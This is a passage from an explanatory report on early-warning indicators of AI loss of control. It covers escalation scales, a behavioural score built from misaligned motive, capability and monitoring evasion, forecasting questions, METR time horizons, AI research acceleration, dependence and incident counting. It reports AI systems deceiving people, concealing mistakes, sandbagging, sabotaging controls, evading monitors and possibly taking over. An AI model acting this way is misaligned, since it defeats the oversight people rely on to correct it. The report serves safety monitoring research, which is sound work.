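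The database case is hard to place on this scale. It was an isolated incident, which suggests level 2, but on their own reading it combined three indicators with concealment and some harm, which would suggest level 4 if any one of that level's signs is enough. Verma gives a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). At level 3 people can still reverse the situation, and at level 4 that ability may start to break down. This test keeps the database case below level 4, since people discovered the deception and contained the damage quickly. However, people often learn whether they can reverse something only by trying.

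The scale mostly grades the evidence, so it depends on how hard people look. A move from level 2 to level 3 could mean that AI systems had become worse or that companies had begun to report more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead grades the loss of control itself, by severity and persistence, as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. The two gradings could differ widely for a well-concealed fault, which might stay at level 1 on the first scale until the loss of control was already strict.

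The institute's method is most useful for giving officials a common language. They know the method from military and cyber defence, and it lets them agree on a response before they need one. Nobody can check whether the seven indicators precede a loss of control, because one has never happened.

### A score from 13 tests of behaviour

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measure models directly instead of consulting a panel. They borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. For AI systems the three factors become misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and they break these down into 13 aspects:

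- Motive covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which is a tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Capability covers autonomy, cyberattack skills, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Evasion covers awareness of being watched, deliberate underperformance on tests, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of controls.

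They ran 29 sets of test tasks on 13 frontier models, averaged the results within each factor, and multiplied the factors:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Multiplying the three factors makes sense if a loss of control needs all of them, since a model with no evasion at all then scores zero however able and ill-motivated it is. But the product can hide how close a model is to danger. A model that scores 0.9 on ability, 0.9 on motivation and 0.1 on evasion has a product of about 0.08, and so does a model that scores 0.43 on each. If a new version of each gains 0.3 in evasion, the first product rises to 0.32 and the second to only 0.13. Anyone who uses the score therefore needs to see the three factors as well.

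The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Their awareness of monitoring averaged 0.71, while deliberate underperformance (0.18) and sabotage (0.21) were much lower. Most models can apparently tell when they are being watched, but so far few do much in response. Greater reasoning ability was associated with worse motives. In three of Alibaba's Qwen models, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive score by 18% to 33%.

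Huang and colleagues also tested their indicators against an outcome, so theirs is the only one of the four lists with anything like a validation. They wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could pursue a harmful objective in a contained environment, with 20 variants of each, for 400 cases in all. An agent failed a case only if it completed the objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Across individual model-scenario pairs it was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation at that level (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

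These figures are encouraging, but there are three reasons for caution. Thirteen models is a small sample, and the usual approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.54 and 0.95. Each scenario also combines one aspect from each factor, so the outcome measure is built from the same framework as the indicators and may miss dangers that the framework leaves out. Finally, the published examples push the agent towards the harm. In one, the agent is instructed to keep a secret copy of dangerous code. A model that does so may be obeying a bad instruction, which is a different fault from breaching its limits unprompted.

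The framework is probably most useful for comparing models before release and showing developers what to repair. Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B only on the motives where it scored above 0.3. Its failure rate on the 400 cases fell from 32% to 25%, and its average score on general ability tests barely changed (from 86.2 to 85.7). Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered the average ability score to 83.5. Combining the targeted training with telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the failure rate to 22%.

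### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

A list of indicators can also come from asking the people it is meant to inform what would change their judgement. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute held hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Interviewees then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would noticeably shift that probability, usually for several intermediate dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

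A team turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions precise enough to resolve without dispute. One question, based on an expert's worry about people losing power to automated administration, resolves positively if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year by 2030, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This is one of the few attempts to quantify the slow loss of human influence.

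Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the final forecast. A question ranks low if the event is very unlikely, even if it would change the forecast a lot, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change the forecast. They express the value as a share of the maximum possible, which is roughly the fraction of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

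The top question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. Next were questions about automated administration (3.6%), revenue from deep learning (1.7%), and a costly effort to disable an AI system that sought power (1.6%). By comparison, the best of ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

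The ranking measures what eight people believe would change their minds. They spent a minute or less on each question, and all were fairly sceptical of extinction from AI, whereas 13 of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%. The first questions resolve only in 2030, so nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will update as they predicted. Anyone can forecast extinction and the four most informative questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

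*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes partly addressing such long waits by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, including judgements of which questions are worth asking. This can reward careful thought long before the outcomes are known, though a group can agree and still be wrong.

Conditional trees help identify what would settle a disagreement, and sometimes they show that one event will not settle it for everyone. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the forecasters who worried about AI expected to learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which fill much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group. A government that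 wants its warnings to persuade both groups would have to watch for both kinds of evidence.

### What an alarm should do to a probability

None of the four lists has yet faced a real loss of control, so a monitoring team has to judge indicators partly by calculation. What matters is how much an indicator changes the probability of the danger, and this depends on three numbers: the base rate, which is how probable the danger was beforehand; the hit rate, which is how often the indicator fires when the danger is present; and the false alarm rate, which is how often it fires when the danger is absent. Bayes' rule combines them:

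P(danger | alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 10% of AI systems of some kind have a dangerous fault, and that an indicator fires for 60% of the faulty systems and 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 systems, it fires for 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 57% (60 of 105). If the indicator instead fires for 30% of the sound systems, there are 270 false alarms alongside the 60 genuine ones, and an alarm raises the probability only to 18%. The alarm is then weak evidence of a fault, because sound systems are so common that most alarms are false.

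Silence is informative as well. When the better indicator doesn't fire, the probability of a fault drops to 4.5% (40 of 895), and with the worse one it drops to 6% (40 of 670). To compare indicators on both counts, one can calculate how much uncertainty each is expected to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p is the entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

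Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A base rate of 10% gives 0.469 bits. The better indicator fires 10.5% of the time, and the probability of the event is then 57%, which is close to an even chance and leaves 0.985 bits. The other 89.5% of the time it does not fire, which leaves 0.263 bits.

expected information = 0.469 − (0.105 × 0.985 + 0.895 × 0.263) ≈ 0.13 bits

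For the worse indicator, the calculation gives 0.469 − (0.33 × 0.684 + 0.67 × 0.326) ≈ 0.025 bits. Its extra false alarms make it about four-fifths less informative than the better indicator. The better indicator removes 28% of the original uncertainty, and the worse one removes 5%. The best question from the conditional trees removes about 6% on a similar measure, so even carefully selected questions about extinction are about as informative as the worse indicator here.

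A high false alarm rate can be tolerable if the indicator rarely misses a fault. Suppose 10% of systems are faulty, and an indicator fires for 90% of the faulty systems and 30% of the sound ones. The probability of a fault rises only to 25% when the indicator fires, but drops to 1.6% when it doesn't, and the indicator provides 0.10 bits of information on average. An alarm would be a poor reason to halt a project, but the absence of one would be a fairly good reason to let it continue.

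People can also reason well about the same alarm and still disagree, because they start from different base rates. The concerned experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed gave an average extinction risk of 17%, while the median expert in an earlier forecasting tournament gave 3%. If both accepted the better indicator's hit and false alarm rates for that question, an alarm would raise the first estimate to 71% and the second to 27%.

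All seven of the institute's indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. If people would have seen at least one case of deception by now whether or not the danger is near, then the indicator "a system deceived somebody" has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100% each, and by the rule its expected information is zero. This indicator can be useful only as a rate or a degree, such as deceptions per million tasks or deceptions that survived an audit.

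Nobody knows the hit and false alarm rates for real loss of control, and the figures above are only illustrations. Researchers can estimate substitute rates by planting a fault in some test models and not in others, then counting how often the indicator fires in each group. This gives a fair idea of the false alarm rate, since models without the fault are easy to obtain. The estimated hit rate is less reliable, because a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises on its own.

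### How a promising list goes wrong

An indicator can pass this test on its own and still add nothing to a list. The better indicator above multiplies the odds of danger by 12, the ratio of its hit rate to its false alarm rate. If two such indicators are independent and both fire, the probability rises from 10% to 94%, and with three it reaches 99.5%. If all three always fire together because they detect the same thing, the correct figure is still 57%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the database case under three indicators, but it is a single event with one set of logs, and treating it as three warnings would overstate the danger in the same way. A rule that counts indicators, as level 4 of their scale does, should therefore count separate sources of evidence, such as network logs, user reports and laboratory tests, which are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A causal map of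 the kind that Cremer and Whittlestone recommend can also help, because it shows which indicators share a cause.

Ranking indicators by information alone tends to favour those that come too late. Events closer to the final harm are more informative about it, and the most informative question in the conditional trees is about an event in which many people have already died. In the earlier example of agents that conceal their mistakes, the response took eight and a half months from the first sign, so an indicator that appeared six months before the harm would be useless, however informative. A sensible procedure is to discard every indicator whose lead time is probably shorter than the response and rank the others by information. Canaries come earliest, but Cremer and Whittlestone warn that one canary ability could lead very quickly to the abilities that depend on it, and they leave adding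 timescales to the maps to future work.

Other indicators stop working because, as Filan warned, the developer or the AI system may be optimising to pass the test. Suppose this reduces the hit rate of the better indicator from 60% to 10%. When the indicator does not fire, an observer who still trusts the old figure concludes that the probability of a fault is 4.5%. The true probability is 9.5%, almost the same as before the test, so the result barely justifies the observer's added confidence.

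The retraining experiment by Huang and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because the training reduced failures on separate cases as well as the scores it targeted. But if developers regularly trained against the 13 aspects, the scores would probably fall faster than the risk, and the correlation of 0.84 would no longer apply. Keeping some tests secret and never training on them would slow this down. Indicators that are hard to fake also stay useful longer. An agent that needs more computing power has to get it from somewhere, and its operators can check their machines and bills, but the agent can easily produce a reassuring account of its own reasoning.

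Finally, a list may contain indicators that nobody can measure. Flexible memory is a plausible early-warning sign, but two researchers could disagree on whether the same model has it. The question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by asking, for each draft, in which cases it would resolve wrongly and whether anyone could practically find out the answer. Their precise thresholds exclude near misses, such as an AI system that froze the assets of 0.9% of a population. Manipulation is even harder to measure, because an observer would need private conversations and some knowledge of how vulnerable each user was. Complaints from users are easier to collect, but they leave out people who were manipulated without noticing.

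## Measuring the pace of AI progress and of dependence on it

The pace of AI progress is easier to measure than manipulation or flexible memory, because researchers can give successive AI systems the same tasks and count the successes. The faster the systems improve, the fewer months of warning an indicator provides. Dependence matters as well, because switching the systems off in response to a warning would cause more disruption if people relied on them heavily.

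### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

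METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

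p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At 80% success it was about 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Taking h as 16 hours, k is 1. On this curve, the model has a 9% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, and reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is a long extrapolation, since METR would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

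METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists common misreadings of the measure. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's work, because the people METR hires come to each task without background knowledge, as a new freelancer would. An employee who knows the project might need far less time. The tasks are also unusually clearly defined, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks a few specific outcomes.

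### Why the doubling times differ

The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so its pace can be summarised as a doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for Time Horizon 1.1: 196 days for models since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Others quote about four months, which is close to the 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023.

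The estimates differ mainly because growth has sped up, so a later starting point gives a steeper line. A later start also leaves fewer models to fit the line to. METR gave a margin of error for the fit since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the fit since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling, out of roughly six between mid-2024 and late 2025, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about five days.

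Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, so more than two of the six doublings that followed fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. The 89-day figure may thus overstate the pace at longer horizons.

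ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026) gives more support to the trend than to the individual horizon estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours could really be 7 or 37. The trend could also be biased. If METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, the long tasks look shorter than they are and the real growth is faster than measured.

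### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of longer tasks that the model mostly fails. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks, and one flawed task could shift it by hours. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, the uncertainty range was 170 to 729 minutes.

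METR (2026) had already reported in February that the suite was nearly saturated. A saturated test is a poor early-warning indicator because it gives about the same reading whether progress continues, stops or speeds up.

METR's remedy, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was to add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which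 is easier in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer.

The old measurements still allow a rough calculation of lead time. Sarma and colleagues suggested software projects of several weeks as a trigger, and a working month of 167 hours is a reasonable stand-in. It is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings:

lead time = log₂(167 / 16) × doubling time ≈ 3.4 × doubling time

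The table compares the result with the example of agents that conceal their mistakes, where the response took 8.5 months from the first sign to working checks.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | Left after an 8.5-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | 1.5 months |
| Four months | 13.5 months | 5 months |
| Seven months | about 24 months | 15 months |

Counting from May 2026, agents would reach a time horizon of one working month in March 2027 at the fastest pace, around the end of June 2027 at the middle pace, and in May 2028 at the slowest. The starting point could be off by 1.2 doublings in either direction, which would shift these dates by three and a half months at the fastest pace and more than eight at the slowest. The horizon at 80% success was about two doublings behind, so it would reach a working month later, by six months at the fastest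 pace.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many tests into one score, offers a partial check. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch's estimate of the index's growth as 14 points a year since late 2024, and the growth on OpenAI's internal version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. According to Naam, the index has risen about five points with each doubling of the 80% horizon. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months on Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's. Both are close to the four-month estimate, and neither is evidence that the pace of the whole frontier has doubled.

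### AI's share of AI research

Developers have begun to publish figures on the automation of AI research, the leading indicator that Sarma and colleagues recommended watching. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities.

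In a November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported how often agents finished such tasks alone. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures do not measure model ability alone.

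Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If they consistently overestimate Claude's role, the 26% is too high but the share still rose. The rise is therefore better evidence than the 26% figure, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

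### Share of the work and speed-up

The share of work that AI does differs from the speed-up it produces. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 50 on coding and 50 on choosing experiments and waiting for results. If an AI agent does the coding in 5 hours, AI has done 50% of the original work, and the project takes 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If the team then has agents write extra software that nobody would have paid for before, AI's share of all the hours worked rises, but the project finishes no sooner.

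If AI makes a share s of the original work go u times as fast, the overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / u)

The earlier formula for runaway automation, 1/(1 − f), is the case in which AI takes no time at all over its share.

Staff at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Progress on Anthropic's capability index was only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures are consistent if staff are 12 times as productive on about half of the work that determines progress and no faster on the rest. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity gains. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had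 shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only up to a limit. If half the time is spent on other work, for instance, output can at most double, unless people start writing code that doesn't help the research. So when a company reports a much larger rise in code, either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the new code has little value. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

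The share of work that Claude leads can also understate the speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, but METR estimates that Anthropic's research is going about twice as fast. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, which doesn't count as work that Claude leads. Machine hours are no better a guide. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent labour produces 3.1 times as much science, and that OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period.

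### Anthropic's test of a twofold speed-up

Anthropic has committed to a threshold based on how much AI speeds up its progress. When AI helps it make two years of progress in one, it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it did not believe it had reached this point and invited METR to examine the claim, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.

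METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. The estimate is therefore almost exactly at the threshold, so the odds that Anthropic has crossed it are roughly even, although Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that it had.

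Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR (2026) had warned in July that anyone who credits AI with faster progress must also estimate what everything else contributed. METR considered explanations such as hiring and new data, and thought they might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year.

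The case also shows how long a change of pace can go unnoticed. Anthropic's trend line steepened around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later, in November 2026. At the four-month doubling time, agents would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks of a working month in about that long. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because several new models have to appear before a steeper slope stands out from the noise. Secrecy also contributes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could pass for a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration is clear only once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report.

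The report changed forecasts, as an informative indicator should. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Christiano, who defended slow takeoff in 2018, now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same trend. But the companies have commercial reasons to advertise progress, so forecasters reasonably gave more weight to an outside group that had seen the data.

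### Success on real research tasks

Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. From figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of agents, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A tenfold gap might be expected, since someone who knows a field well can often finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained.

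He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks may explain how this can happen while other measures climb quickly. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The two rates for October give about 2.2 hours, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported on. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

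The 50% horizon is a better guide than the 80% horizon to how fast AI research might accelerate, because a researcher who can recognise and discard failed attempts gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. For an agent that works without supervision, where a failure may do damage before anyone sees it, even an 80% success rate is probably too low.

### Economic growth as a signal

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues against waiting for AI progress to appear in the economy, even though progress is hard to judge from tests and Christiano defines takeoff in terms of growth. It argues that the important event for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and faster growth, but different abilities could cause each, with different delays.

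He thinks the point of no return will probably come before AI speeds up economic growth. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day might be worth the money as the hidden adviser to a political faction, whereas automating ordinary jobs takes AI that is cheaper than people. Growth across the world economy also requires new products, trials and factories, which could take years, and governments might keep their best systems off the market. Power can change hands quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with aims of its own might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that the existing safeguards were adequate.

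European expansion is a partial precedent for power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and Christiano objected to this one.

In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett supported the case by citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation and so may have lowered output at first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could put a system to work and raise growth before a much better one existed. That is plausible for software, but less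 so for anything that needs a factory or a regulator's approval.

The revenue of AI companies should move sooner. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company grew any faster than before.

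Rapid growth in AI revenue may not show clearly in GDP until its effect is large. Suppose AI revenue is 0.1% of world output and grows eightfold a year. After one year it is 0.8% and has added at most 0.7 percentage points to growth, which could be hidden by ordinary variation in growth. In the second year it reaches 6.4% and adds more than five points, which would be unmistakable.

### Measuring dependence

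Revenue and usage figures show how much people do with AI. Dependence is how much worse off they would be if they had to stop using it. It can rise without any change in usage, for instance if the staff who can do the work without AI leave.

OpenAI has published some of the few figures that bear on dependence. In October, its median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades are hypothetical, but they measure the loss from withdrawing agents more directly than spending does.

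The decline of alternatives to AI agents may be a better sign of dependence. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. The company presents this as a saving, and it probably is. But it also means fewer people practise giving that help, so this support would take longer to rebuild if the agents became unavailable or untrustworthy.

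Autonomy is also part of dependence, because people who no longer check an agent's work can't easily take that work back. By October OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day, and by mid-month more than a tenth had run at least 16 agents at once, according to iXBT. At that average, a researcher who spends two hours a day checking has less than three minutes for each hour of agent work. The share of tasks in which a human intervenes is a useful measure, but it could fall because agents need less help or because people have stopped checking. An organisation could distinguish these causes by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch.

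The decisions that people hand over to agents are harder to count. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce by phase of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. But an agent might write thousands of lines of code for an experiment and one sentence recommending that the team abandon it, and if the team nearly always agrees, that sentence matters more than the code. A better measure would be how often people reject an agent's recommendations on consequential questions. The interviews in OpenAI's November report come closer to this. Researchers there credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's recent models, though some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas together with an agent.

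### Slower recovery before a tipping point

None of these measures shows when dependence would become hard to reverse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk assumes a threshold of this kind, and work on ecosystems and climate suggests a possible warning sign called critical slowing down. A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance. As it approaches a tipping point, whatever pulls it back weakens, so it recovers more slowly and disturbances pile up. A simple model has x as the distance from normal and a as the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one period:

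x(next period) = a × x(this period) + new shock

variance of x = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

Here a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one period. If a is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one period and the variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. At 0.9, halving takes between six and seven periods and the variance is 5.3 times as large as that of the shocks. At 0.99, halving takes 69 periods and the variance is 50 times as large. A monitor who saw recovery slow and variance rise could in principle tell that a tipping point was approaching without knowing where it lies. Ecologists who gradually added predatory fish to a lake saw similar signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

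Nobody appears to have shown that critical slowing down applies to dependence on AI, and there are reasons to doubt it would be usable. The theory describes a system close to a steady state under slowly rising pressure, whereas AI use is growing several-fold a year, and fast growth raises variance by itself. With only 24 monthly readings, the margin of error on a would also be around 0.2, too wide to distinguish a fairly resilient system from one near the edge. And a single large shock can push a system over its threshold without any slowing beforehand.

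Recovery time is worth recording whether or not a tipping point exists. If a hospital department needs two hours to catch up after its AI service fails, and two days after an equally long failure a year later, it has lost skills or spare capacity. Planned drills would give cleaner figures than accidental outages.

Such a drill has to restrict every model that researchers could switch to, as an episode at OpenAI shows. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and the computing power assigned to them in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. They could evidently manage with less access to one family of models, but the episode didn't test whether they could work without AI.

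## Recording and counting failures in deployed systems

Test scores and spending figures show how fast AI is advancing and how heavily people rely on it, but only a record of failures in ordinary use shows what goes wrong as a result. To make such a record useful, its keepers define what counts as a failure, collect reports, remove duplicates, classify each case by cause and severity, divide the totals by how much people use the systems, and then look for a trend. Published counts of AI incidents usually are not divided by use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw total therefore mixes how often each use does harm, how much use there is, and how readily people report incidents.

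### What counts as a failure

In December 2025 a plane lost cabin pressure and an automatic system landed it safely. *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news reports, classes the landing as an AI incident. According to the entry, nobody was harmed, but the landing qualifies because the AI was pivotal in preventing harm. If successes count as incidents, the total rises as AI saves more people, and an improvement in safety looks like an increase in failures.

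The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms and near harms that opened in November 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) adds two categories to its rules. An issue is a notice that an incident is likely unless the people who deploy AI act. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as one already on the list. Grouping variants keeps the list short and helps readers spot new kinds of failure, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how many people a known fault has hurt.

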